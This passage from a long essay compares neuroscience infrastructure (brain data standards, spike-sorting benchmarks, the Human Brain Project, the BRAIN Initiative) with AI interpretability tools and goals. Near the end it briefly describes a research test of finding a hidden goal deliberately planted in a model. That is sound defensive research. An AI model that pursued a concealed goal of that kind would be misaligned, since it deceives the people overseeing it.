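| Which neurons connect | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus rough connection strengths | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

Knowing which neurons connect rules out very little when most neurons connect to most others. Brains are sparsely connected, which helps explain why the fly model worked.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. Without knowing those features, they could not have found that most of the autoencoders missed over 90% of them.

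A method that fails on a planted mechanism will probably fail on messier natural ones, but success doesn't show that it can handle them. People plant mechanisms that they can describe, so the test favours methods that look for tidy ones. A mechanism written by hand may also be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network, whereas training tends to produce units that respond to several things. Researchers should damage the planted mechanism to confirm that the network relies on it. If training has created a second route to the same answer, a method could lose points for correctly reporting that route.

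### What full access guarantees

With a network's weights, researchers can calculate its output for any input and the result of any intervention they can specify. If an explanation makes a wrong prediction, the error can't be due to a missing connection or a noisy recording. Neuroscientists can't do these calculations for the fly, because their map of its connections lacks too much of what determines a neuron's activity. But the map does show which neurons almost certainly aren't directly connected. Without that information, Lappalainen and colleagues would have had to estimate well over a million parameters instead of 734.

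That advantage largely disappears in language models, where most units in one layer can influence most units in the next. Researchers know the exact connection strengths instead, and the digit networks suggest that knowing the strengths can make up for dense wiring. But the experiments on those networks tested whether a copy reproduces the original's activity. Interpretability researchers can record that activity directly, so they don't have the problem that the best result from fly connectomics solves.

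Interpretability researchers face a problem closer to that of Jonas and Kording, whose simulator could reproduce every step of Donkey Kong but didn't provide an explanation of any of them. Full access lets researchers test an explanation once they have one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one, that only one will fit or that it will be short enough for a person to follow. The worst-case results on circuit discovery show that even a well-defined search may take too long.

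The fly model partly supports Olah's view that better access speeds progress, because a better map led to better predictions. The chip suggests that access helps much less when researchers don't know what to look for.

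## Shared data, software and standards

The maps of the fly's brain improved quickly, in part because each team could load the previous team's cell types and compare them with its own. Most neuroscience data has been harder to reuse. A lab may store its recordings in a private format, with labels that only one student understands. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have built common formats, archives and programs to solve this problem. The histories of these projects show how reuse happened and sometimes why it didn't, but not how much slower neuroscience would have been without them.

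### What a data standard fixes

The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) began as a way to save curators work. Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues (2024) recall in *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)* that an earlier archive at Stanford needed a curator to help rearrange each dataset scientists sent in. This was expensive and limited how much data the archive could accept. For its successor, the Stanford group wanted scientists to arrange their own data and have software check the result. A meeting in January 2015 produced the first outline of BIDS, and the official version appeared in June 2016.

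BIDS fixes where each file goes, what its name is and which facts must accompany it. Suppose a volunteer looks at faces in an fMRI scanner. That person's folder, `sub-01`, has a subfolder called `func` with three files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `sub-01_task-faces_bold.nii.gz` | The scans, in a format that nearly all major analysis programs can open |
| `sub-01_task-faces_bold.json` | Scanner settings, such as the time between one scan of the brain and the next |
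| `sub-01_task-faces_events.tsv` | A table of when each picture appeared, for how long and of what type |

The third file gives the timing of the task, which a program needs to fit the usual fMRI model to every voxel. BIDS requires these times in seconds, so nobody has to guess whether "12" means the twelfth second or the twelfth scan.

Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) is the corresponding standard for recordings from neurons. *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (Rübel, Tritt and colleagues, 2022) presents the standard and its software. An NWB file can hold everything from a session. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) describes files that each cover one mouse in one session and contain the spike times or fluorescence traces, what was on the screen at each moment, and the mouse's running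 speed and pupil size.

A standard is useful only if people adopt it, so the BIDS team used existing formats and plain text wherever it could, and accepted that some unusual experiments wouldn't fit. It rejected a second image format, MINC, which Poldrack and colleagues consider technically superior, because allowing it would have meant that every program had to support both formats.

The biggest incentive to adopt BIDS was probably free software, and it applied even to labs that never intended to share their data. Developers packaged analysis programs as "BIDS Apps", which run on any dataset in the BIDS layout. A lab that arranged its scans this way could immediately use fMRIPrep, a popular program that prepares scans for analysis.

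### How much of the data people reuse

OpenNeuro, the archive that BIDS was designed for, held more than 850 datasets from over 34,000 people by June 2023 and has since passed 1,000. When it had a little over 600 datasets, its team counted more than 150 publications that had reused its data.

DANDI, launched in 2020, is the main archive for recordings from neurons. It accepts them only in NWB format, according to *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, and lets scientists keep new data private for a limited time. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* puts DANDI's size at about 885 terabytes, in more than 800 datasets from 21 species. Total downloads passed 8 petabytes in 2025, about nine times the size of the archive. Download volume is weak evidence of scientific use, because people can download data without publishing anything from it, and a few popular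 datasets may account for most of the traffic.

Usage is very uneven in the archives that people have studied. *Pennsieve*, a paper about another archive, reports 10,432 downloads of 271 datasets, with a few datasets getting far more than the rest. De Vries and colleagues went through the 111 publications on the website of CRCNS, an archive that one lab started in 2008. They found that researchers had reused only 28 of the archive's 150 datasets, four of them more than ten times each.

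CRCNS doesn't enforce a format, which makes its data harder to use. But format can't be the whole explanation, since scientists learned the layouts of those four popular datasets anyway. Making data easier to reuse with a standard helps little if nobody else needs the data.

Data reuse also depends on researchers' habits. *EEG biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases* reviewed 226 studies that used EEG, which records brain activity from the scalp, and found that only 63 used public data. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience’s open-data revolution is just getting started*, Benjamin Dichter attributes limited reuse to a lack of awareness, technical difficulty and a culture that values new data over old. He has a financial stake in the success of NWB and DANDI, but *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* lists similar obstacles and adds that scientists have to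 trust the quality of data they didn't collect.

### Surveys made for other people

The Allen Institute in Seattle collects data mainly for others to analyse. For its survey of the mouse visual system, it showed awake mice a standard set of patterns, photographs and films. It recorded more than 63,000 neurons with calcium imaging and more than 40,000 with Neuropixels, and released the data before publishing its own analyses. De Vries and colleagues counted 104 papers and preprints that had reused these two datasets by the end of 2022, with first authors at 50 institutions.

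Some discoveries were unrelated to the survey's purpose. The recording probes had to pass through the hippocampus to reach both the visual cortex and the thalamus, so the institute recorded neurons there as well. At least three publications used these extra recordings. One found that hippocampal neurons responded to particular moments in a film but stopped doing so when the frames were shuffled, while neurons in the visual cortex still responded.

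Jordan Farrell was studying two kinds of activity in the hippocampus when the COVID-19 pandemic closed his lab and stopped his experiments. According to Dichter, he used recordings from the Allen Institute's Neuropixels survey and a London lab, then did a few targeted experiments of his own once restrictions eased. New papers still analyse the survey, including *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas*.

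These cases clearly pass the reuse test for compounding, but their overall contribution is harder to judge. Some of the 104 teams would have studied something equally useful if the survey hadn't existed, and many used the data only to test software.

### Six programs and one recording

Labs can choose from many spike-sorting programs. Kilosort is among the most widely used, and the Allen Institute used Kilosort2 for the survey. Suite2p does the equivalent job for calcium imaging. It lines up the frames of a film, outlines the cells and measures the brightness of each.

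Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, built software that runs different sorting programs in the same way and compares their results. They tried six programs, with default settings, on 15 minutes of an Allen Institute recording. Each program produced a list of candidate neurons, and the team matched candidates between lists by the timing of their spikes. The agreement between two candidates is

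*m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *m*)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of spikes and *m* is the number that coincide to within 0.4 milliseconds. If one has 1,000 spikes, the other has 800 and 700 coincide, the agreement is 700/1,100, or 64%. Anything above 50% counted as the same neuron.

The team then repeated the comparison on a simulated recording, in which it knew the right answer:

| | Real recording | Simulated recording |
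|---|---|---|
| Actual neurons | Unknown | 250 |
| Candidates per program | 187 to 628 | 189 to 458 |
| Candidates on all six lists combined | About 2,000 | 1,921 |
| Neurons that all six programs found | 33 | 139 |

The programs agree poorly, though not quite as poorly as the 7% that Buccino and colleagues report. They divide the 139 shared neurons by the 1,921 entries in the combined lists, which count a neuron once for each program that finds it. All six programs found the 139 shared neurons, so these account for 6 × 139 = 834 entries, or 43% of the total. The same calculation gives about 10% for the real recording.

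In the simulation, most of the disagreement came from false candidates. Kilosort2 found the most real neurons, 245 of the 250, but it also reported 147 that didn't exist. Almost all the false candidates appeared on only one program's list, while most real neurons appeared on several. Scientists can therefore remove most of the errors by keeping only candidates that at least two programs find, but they will also lose some real neurons, especially if they run only two or three programs.

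Human judgement is not a fully reliable reference either. Two experts separately cleaned up Kilosort2's results for the real recording and agreed on 226 of 351 neurons, or 64%.

Real neurons are messier than the simulated ones, which fired independently of each other. The programs tested were also 2020 versions, and newer ones may agree more. Developers have a shared test to improve against, as GENIE's engineers had for calcium indicators. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* scores ten programs on recordings with known answers, and some developers have already improved their software in response.

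### One experiment in many labs

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) is a group of labs in Europe and the United States that all run the same experiment. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse receives a drop of water if it succeeds. The group's founding plan, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, called for two labs to record from every brain location so that they could check each other's results.

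In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), ten labs aimed Neuropixels probes at the same spot in the mouse brain, using the same surgery, training, equipment and software. They made 121 recordings and kept 82 after removing those with missing data, excessive noise or too few trials.

Even hitting the same spot was difficult. On average, the devices entered the brain about 0.36 millimetres from the planned point and 7.5 degrees off the planned angle, and some missed the deeper target regions. The errors were similar in size across labs, so better training at a few labs wouldn't have solved the problem.

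Basic measurements reproduced well across labs. The team compared five of them, including firing rate and the number of neurons per recording site, in each of five brain regions. Only one of the 25 comparisons showed a significant difference between labs. A classifier trained on these measurements could identify the brain region a recording came from, but not the lab that made it.

Results about what the neurons do were less dependable. In one part of the thalamus, one lab found no average change in firing when the mice started to move, while another found a large one. The team found no explanation in the mice's behaviour or the neurons' positions. Some differences that were obvious in the pooled data would have been unclear from any single lab's data. The labs' results agreed better when the team described each neuron by its response to many things at once, such as the pattern, the choice,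 the reward and the mouse's movements.

Each lab had about eight usable recordings, so these tests could easily have missed small differences. The labs had also agreed on every detail in advance, which independent labs rarely do. Banga and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on how well findings in the wider literature are likely to reproduce.

The group's largest product is a map of activity across the mouse brain during the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 labs, covering 279 brain areas. Signals about the striped pattern appeared briefly in the visual areas and then spread to a limited set of other regions, while signals about movement and reward appeared almost everywhere.

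No single lab could have covered so many areas in a reasonable time, and comparing areas would mean little if each lab had used its own task. But the map shows only correlations, and Meshulam and colleagues point out that researchers have sometimes silenced regions with such signals and seen little effect on behaviour.

The number of neurons in the map also depends heavily on spike sorting. A version of Kilosort reported 621,733 candidate neurons, some of them mixtures of several cells, and only 75,708 (12%) passed the checks for well-isolated neurons. The main analyses used only well-isolated neurons, so the larger number does not describe their dataset.

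Other groups have begun to use the map. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* describes a model, trained on data from 20 of the mice, that infers activity in brain areas missing from an animal's recordings.

### What sharing costs

Someone has to maintain a standard after its inventors move on. Chris Gorgolewski, who led BIDS, left academia in March 2019, and Poldrack and colleagues describe what followed as an "existential crisis". Users elected a steering group that October, and the project continued. Funding is still a problem because many BIDS maintainers depend on three- to five-year grants.

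Smaller projects are more fragile. Gillon, Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Data In Neurophysiology* that useful software can become unusable when the student or postdoc who wrote it leaves, and they want funders to pay for permanent software staff. Even the Allen Institute stopped building a web page of summary plots for each new survey, partly because of the cost.

A successful standard is also hard to change. BIDS sorts files by person and then by type of scan. This works well for raw scans, but a result that combines several types of scan has no obvious place in this layout. Poldrack and colleagues expect years of discussion about a new version, because changing the layout would break existing programs.

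Setting a standard too late would also have caused problems, because every lab would have kept inventing its own. When BIDS was introduced, most imaging labs already designed their experiments in similar ways and used the same basic file format, so the standard was mostly based on common practice. A field whose methods change every year has fewer shared practices on which to base a standard.

Labs also have to decide how much data to keep. Spike times take up far less space than the voltage recordings they come from, which can run to terabytes. But if a lab deletes the recordings, nobody can sort them again with a better program, and someone might want to because different programs give different results. The Allen Institute puts both online, which most labs would struggle to afford.

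### Shared tools for language models

Interpretability researchers need archives of recordings less than neuroscientists do, because anyone with a model's weights can run the same text through the model again and get practically the same activations. They benefit more from sharing code, trained models and sparse autoencoders, the last two of which are expensive to make.

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, is the closest equivalent to BIDS. Developers of language models name the parts of their models differently, so code written for one may fail on another. TransformerLens gives matching parts the same name in dozens of open models. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` always refers to the running total after the sixth layer (numbering starts at zero). The library originally did this by rewriting each kind of model in its own code, so someone had to add every new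 design by hand.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a library and a service for experiments on large models. The library, NNsight, lets researchers read and change activations while a model runs its original code. The service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), runs experiments that researchers submit on shared computers and returns the results. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than ten 80-gigabyte processors can hold, and few university labs have that much hardware to spare. The Allen Institute has a similar programme for neuroscience, called OpenScope, which runs experiments on mice proposed by outside researchers.

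Gemma Scope resembles the Allen surveys. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on its open Gemma 2 models and released them publicly. A second version, for the Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up a feature in these and other autoencoders, read the text that activates it and try using it to steer a model. In 2025, Anthropic released open-source software for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that led a model to a particular output. The software works on several small open models, and people can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia.

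There seems to be no count of papers that reuse these tools, as there is for the Allen surveys. Reuse of models is easier to see. Studies led or written by Heap, Karvonen, Méloux, and Paulo and Belrose all tested methods on Pythia language models, as did *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Using the same models made their results easier to compare. But sharing a model is more like studying the same species than building on another lab's findings.

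Sharing a dictionary carries a risk that sharing a model doesn't. Teams that all study the same Gemma Scope autoencoder will see the same features, so they won't notice the differences between training runs that Paulo and Belrose found. One remedy, modeled on SpikeInterface, is to release several dictionaries for each layer and mark the features that appear in more than one. The comparison isn't exact, because a feature found in only one dictionary may still describe something real, whereas a spike that no neuron fired is an error.

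With a common file format, outsiders still couldn't use any of these tools on a closed model, and if the company withdrew the model, they couldn't even repeat experiments on its answers.

NDIF points to a partial solution, since its users never need a copy of the weights. A company could likewise run outsiders' experiments on its own computers and return only the results. It would have to limit what they could request, because enough activations might reveal how the model works or help someone copy it. The company would also decide which experiments to allow, so outsiders would still need its permission to check its claims.

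## The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

The DANDI archive belongs to the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme that President Barack Obama announced in April 2013. Six months later, the European Union launched the Human Brain Project. Both were decade-long public programmes, far larger than an ordinary neuroscience grant. The Human Brain Project focused on simulating a human brain on a computer, while the BRAIN Initiative began by funding better instruments.

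### Building a brain in software

Europe's Human Brain Project grew partly out of the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, where Henry Markram and his colleagues simulated brain tissue. Markram told a TED audience in 2009, "Our mission is to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain," according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. He argued that animal experiments could reveal only so much about people, and that drugs for mental disorders were found mostly by trial and error. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) recalls that Markram also promised in that talk to send a hologram of a simulated brain to the conference ten years later if Blue Brain succeeded.

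In a bottom-up simulation, researchers describe each neuron by its shape, its electrical properties and its synapses. They connect many of these neurons in software and calculate how their voltages change. If the details are right, realistic activity should appear even though nobody knows in advance what the circuit computes.

But scientists didn't have the details. In a 2014 essay that Mineault quotes, the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini wrote that most of the relevant facts about the insides of cells were unknown, and that putting them all into a vast simulation was unlikely to reveal the computations. Many of the tools for measuring these details didn't exist, and the project never planned to measure them. Lappalainen and colleagues later had a wiring map of the fly's visual system, but they still had to fill in such details by training their model. The Human Brain Project started without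 a comparable map of any mammal's brain.

The Human Brain Project's grant proposal also had the less dramatic aim of providing computing infrastructure for scientists worldwide. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the official final evaluation, quotes the proposal as promising to provide this infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". People tend to call the project a success if they judge it by the infrastructure and a failure if they judge it by the emulation.

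*Prediction is difficult, especially about the future* gives the Human Brain Project's planned budget, announced by the EU in February 2013, as one billion euros. By 2023 the EU had paid €607 million. EOC's *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements* puts the combined budget of the project and its sister programme on graphene at €1.2 billion, or about €600 million each, so the EU doesn't seem to have made a large cut. The announced billion probably included money from other sources.

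### The revolt of 2014

In July 2014, less than a year after the Human Brain Project launched, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission. A month earlier, the project had decided to shut down its division on cognitive architectures, one of the few parts concerned with how the brain produces thought and behaviour. The signatories objected that the project had become too narrow. They asked for a review of its science and governance, and for an independent steering committee.

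*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* puts the number of protesting neuroscientists at almost 800 and describes critics who found the project both too grandiose and too narrow. A simulation of the whole brain was more than anyone could build, and the attempt took money from many smaller projects with different approaches. These critics accepted simulation but wanted research questions to drive it. Xiao-Jing Wang, for example, had built models that show how connected neurons can stay active after a stimulus ends, which may be how people hold something in mind. Chris Eliasmith's model Spaun used 2.5 million simplified neurons to do simple arithmetic and reasoning problems.

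The project's board of directors began a mediation in September 2014. A committee of 27 people, some from the project and some from outside, published its report in March 2015, according to The Long and Short's *The billion piece puzzle*. It recommended that the project:

- set concrete goals that it could reach in the time available, and concentrate on fewer activities
- build complementary models at several scales instead of relying on one
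- bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back in
- reserve part of the budget for open competitions that outside scientists could enter
- describe its mission accurately to the public.

Pipa and colleagues write that the Human Brain Project followed all the recommendations. Markram lost the leadership in 2015. Scientists and engineers now had to work together to specify each tool before building it, and the project adopted fewer and clearer scientific goals.

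Observers draw nearly opposite lessons about governance. Mineault thinks a consortium of more than 100 institutions creates so much friction that it needs a single leader with a bold but achievable vision, and that Markram promised too much. Pipa and colleagues credit the recovery partly to less centralised decision-making. Both explanations fit, because Markram's removal and the reforms to decision-making happened at about the same time.

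### What the project left behind

By the time it ended in 2023, the Human Brain Project had involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. They had produced over 3,000 publications and founded 12 companies. The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform that includes access to supercomputers. At the time of the final assessment, it had 1,029 datasets, 225 software applications and 250 models. It had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended.

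One of the platform's best-known resources is a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells and mapped where their arrangement changed. The atlas has more than 200 maps of brain regions, which combine several people's brains to show how likely a given point is to belong to a region. Other scientists can reuse the atlas whether or not they believe in simulating a brain.

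The project also developed two computer systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, with designs partly based on neurons, and opened them to outside users. Its most advanced medical application is the Virtual Epileptic Patient. Researchers use a patient's brain scans to build a model, simulate seizures in it and estimate where the real ones start, which could help surgeons decide what to remove. Pipa and colleagues' high hopes for the method were premature, because the results of a clinical trial were not yet available when they finished their assessment in July 2024.

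The project didn't simulate the whole human brain, according to a feature on Redian News. The feature quotes Thomas Skordas, a senior European Commission official, who says in the project's defence that "hardly anyone believed in the potential of big data" for this purpose when it began. In Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*, Katrin Amunts, the project's last director, credits it with "a pioneering role for digital brain research". Neither defends the original goal. Mineault notes that reviewers of one recent simulation paper from the collaboration judged its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

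Pipa and colleagues are much more positive, describing a "transformative impact" on several fields. They are independent experts, but they wrote for the Commission, which had funded the project. Much of their evidence consists of counts, and the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, which it had chosen itself. Counts show that many people did research with the money, but not whether €607 million in ordinary grants would have achieved more.

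The assessment also acknowledges that scientists still don't fully understand the brain, that connecting small-scale models to behaviour is at an early stage, and that most researchers can't afford the computing for cell-level simulations. In January 2024 the Commission gave EBRAINS another €38 million to last until 2026, or around €13 million a year, compared with an average of €61 million a year for the whole project.

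### Instruments before discoveries

The BRAIN Initiative also began with an ambitious proposal, the Brain Activity Map, which a few scientists, including Rafael Yuste, put forward at a meeting near London in September 2011. They wanted tools that could record and control every neuron in a circuit, such as an animal's whole brain or an area of human cortex. Their goal was a technical ability, though, and didn't depend on any theory of how the brain works.

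After Obama's announcement, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a group of scientists led by Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome to turn the idea into a plan. Their report, *BRAIN 2025* (2014), included a timetable, milestones and cost estimates. According to slides from The Brain Forum, the first five years would emphasise technology and the next five would emphasise discovery.

An advantage of this order is that scientists who disagree about how the visual cortex works can test their ideas with the same recording device, which remains useful even if most of those ideas are wrong. A simulation of the whole brain depends on many assumptions at once, and a user who rejects one of them may have little use for the result.

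John Krakauer and colleagues object that scientists can't rely on tools to decide which questions to ask. According to Scientific American, they argue that researchers first need to study natural behaviour carefully, and that recording or manipulating neurons without that context can lead to false explanations. Their example is "mirror neurons", which are active both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. Understanding is something the whole animal does, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this activity that the cells understand the action.

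The BRAIN Initiative's main products include large atlases of cell types and several data archives. It also supported the later stages of MICrONS, the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, but NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says the first money for that map came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Private institutions were important too. The GCaMP6 calcium indicators came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and the Allen Institute had started its surveys before the initiative existed. The BRAIN Initiative therefore deserves only part of the credit for the decade's good progress in neuroscience tools.

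Treatments have come more slowly. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) makes the case for the programme with a pilot study of severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers found patterns of amygdala activity that accompanied fear and traumatic memories, then programmed implants to detect such activity and respond with electrical stimulation. Montojo, who heads the Dana Foundation and has worked with the initiative for more than a decade, calls the study small and the first of its kind. It shows that a treatment may be possible, which is a modest result after 12 years.

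### A budget with a cliff in it

US agencies together spent about $100 million on the BRAIN Initiative in fiscal year 2014, and the government proposed more than $434 million for 2017, according to The Kavli Foundation's *The BRAIN Initiative*. NIH became the main funder. Its BRAIN funding comes partly from a base budget that Congress sets each year and partly from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year until 2026. The totals below come from NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, except for 2026, which comes from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*.

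| Fiscal year | Base (millions) | Cures Act (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 | $152 | $620 |
| 2023 | $230 | $450 | $680 |
| 2024 | $230 | $172 | $402 |
| 2025 | $230 | $91 | $321 |
| 2026 | $234 | $195 | $429 |

The total fell by more than half in two years because of the Cures Act's funding schedule, set in 2016, and a cut Congress made in 2023. That year the Act provided an extra $298 million, and Congress took the opportunity to cut base funding by $238 million. The Cures Act money then dropped as scheduled, and Congress didn't restore the base funding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that NIH's funding for precision medicine and brain research fell by $280 million in 2025 for the same reason. The BRAIN Initiative's share of that was $81 million.

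The 2026 increase was also scheduled. Congress passed that year's budget in early February, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Cures Act money stops after 2026. Unless Congress raises the base, the programme will then have about $234 million a year, 45% less than in 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million, the same as the 2022 base.

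The initiative's leadership has also been unstable. The directors of two NIH institutes run it together. One post has had only an acting director since June 2024, and the Trump administration removed Walter Koroshetz from the other around the end of 2025. Fierce Biotech's *NIH instability grows with exit of neuro director* reported that half of NIH's institutes had interim leaders at the time.

In November 2025 the BRAIN Initiative published a road map for its next ten years. The plan proposes connecting the initiative's databases, developing treatments that target particular circuits, doing more research on humans and combining neuroscience with AI. The databases now hold nearly 12 petabytes in nine separate repositories, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Outside scientists led the working groups behind the two earlier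 plans, but this one started from a survey of about 100 people who work for the initiative. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, found it reasonable but too vague about how to reach its goals.

New grants also favour teams. On 31 August 2026, NIH invited groups of three to six investigators to apply within 38 days for about $1 million a year, on condition that they coordinate closely and share their work. "A month is crazy," a former grant recipient says in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Such a short deadline favours teams that already exist. At the initiative's 2026 meeting, Mineault found people discussing further changes to how NIH organises the work, and described the mood as "febrile".

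### Checking the predictions of 2014

In November 2014, many of the people planning these programmes contributed to a book called *The Future of the Brain*, and its editors invited readers to check its claims ten years later. Mineault did so in August 2026:

| What the book expected | How it turned out, in Mineault's view |
|---|---|
| The Allen Institute would map cell types, connections and responses to images | It did, and the data are free online |
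| Large simulations would disappoint, and the public would withdraw support in the 2020s | Right about the disappointment, but the backlash came years earlier |
| New tools would let scientists measure far more of the brain | They did, though often by a different method from the one proposed |
| Neuroscience would lead to treatments | This is still hard |
| Technologies that grow exponentially would advance at a certain pace | People forecast this very badly |

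He also thinks that the tools for analysing data have changed surprisingly little, with one big exception.

The third row is the most useful for planning research. Authors who explained why a measurement would be valuable were often right, even if their proposed method failed, and other scientists could pursue the same aim another way. Mineault's example is PRISM, which labels neurons with DNA barcodes and expands the tissue so that researchers can trace the cells more easily.

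The first row is weaker evidence of foresight. Christof Koch, who co-wrote the book's afterword, was the Allen Institute's chief scientist, and in the afterword a time traveller from 2064 praises the institute for organising neuroscience into large teams. Mineault says that people with a detailed plan, a budget and an organisation can usually make their own predictions come true. Markram had all three but his project failed, so the plan also has to be feasible. Mineault believes that observers could see the problem early, and the 2014 letter supports him. But warning signs are easier to identify after a project has failed, and critics presumably said similar things about some big projects that succeeded.

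### Why two cases can't settle the question

The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative differed in much more than their goals, so comparing them doesn't show that funding tools works and funding a grand goal doesn't. The Human Brain Project was a single consortium with a long-term commitment from the EU. The BRAIN Initiative spread its money through ten NIH institutes that chose among competing applications and depended on Congress for funding every year. NIH's budget for it in 2023 alone was similar to everything the EU paid for the Human Brain Project in ten years. In *Mapping the human brain*, Modic and Feldman argue that politics and institutions shaped the differences between the two programmes.

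A slightly better comparison is between the Human Brain Project before and after 2015. Many of the same institutions worked for the same funder in both periods, but after 2015 they focused more on shared infrastructure, and critics have been kinder to what they produced. But the project's leader and decision-making changed along with its goals, so the improvement can't be credited to the goals alone.

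The two programmes are also judged by different standards. The Human Brain Project's failure to simulate a human brain is obvious. The BRAIN Initiative funds hundreds of tools, so it will almost always have some successes to report, and few people will remember the tools that nobody used. Movshon's complaint about the new road map applies here, because scientists can learn something from failing to reach a specific goal.

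The contrast does support the narrower conclusion that a project is in trouble if it commits most of its money to one product that depends on measurements nobody can yet make. The Human Brain Project would have had this problem however it was governed, and critics pointed it out before the results were known.

### One goal or many tools for interpretability

The most ambitious goal in interpretability is to reverse-engineer a whole network, so that people can explain everything it computes. This goal resembles Markram's in scale, but he wanted to build a working copy of the brain, while anyone with a model's weights already has a working copy of the network. Having that copy doesn't explain how the network works, which suggests that even with a perfect simulated brain, neuroscientists would still have had most of their work to do.

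The risk that nobody can say when full reverse engineering is finished, or use a half-finished version, is therefore a greater obstacle than missing measurements. Dario Amodei's "MRI for AI", which would reliably detect most of a model's problems, is a better goal in this respect. Its deadline is 2027, and it doesn't depend on one method, so other researchers could reach it with tools he didn't anticipate.

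The SAEBench results support a more decentralised approach, because a funder who had backed one sparse autoencoder design for its reconstruction score would have chosen badly. But Yves Frégnac's warning about neuroscience also applies to this approach: tools and data can multiply for years while theory hardly advances.

These positions are compatible if funders specify what they want people to be able to do and let several groups compete to do it. Funders would also have to pay for maintenance, because public libraries of features and shared computing services for large models need steady funding. The BRAIN Initiative's budget shows how a temporary increase can leave a programme with less permanent funding than it had before.

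## What interpretability's own record shows

Two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have recently stopped treating fully reverse engineering a network as their main goal. Both gave their own reasons for the change, whereas the Human Brain Project changed course after hundreds of outside scientists protested.

### Two laboratories change their goals

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced DeepMind's change of approach. The team was disappointed that ambitious reverse engineering had achieved so little, in its own work and elsewhere. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models act over many steps in complicated settings and write long chains of reasoning.

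The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then looks for a proxy task, a test with a clear result that should track progress towards that goal. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately given a model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probing classifier.

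This approach owes a lot to the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it made "significant tactical errors" by judging autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant, a weakness that SAEBench also exposed. The team learned more from a prediction that could fail. It expected a classifier using a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary classifier, but the interpretable one mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still finds them useful for discovering things it wasn't looking for.

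Reactions to the change were mixed. One commenter objected that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third quoted Thomas Kuhn's view that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that its practitioners consider acute.

*Balancing rigor and utility* mostly supports the new approach, but points out that researchers may not notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more critical, arguing that if every method has to beat easier ones that ignore the model's internals, the surviving methods will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The engineers of calcium indicators dealt with a similar problem by moving their screen from kidney cells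 to neurons and testing the best performers in live animals. The nearest equivalent for interpretability would be to use the methods that do best on proxy tasks to investigate real incidents.

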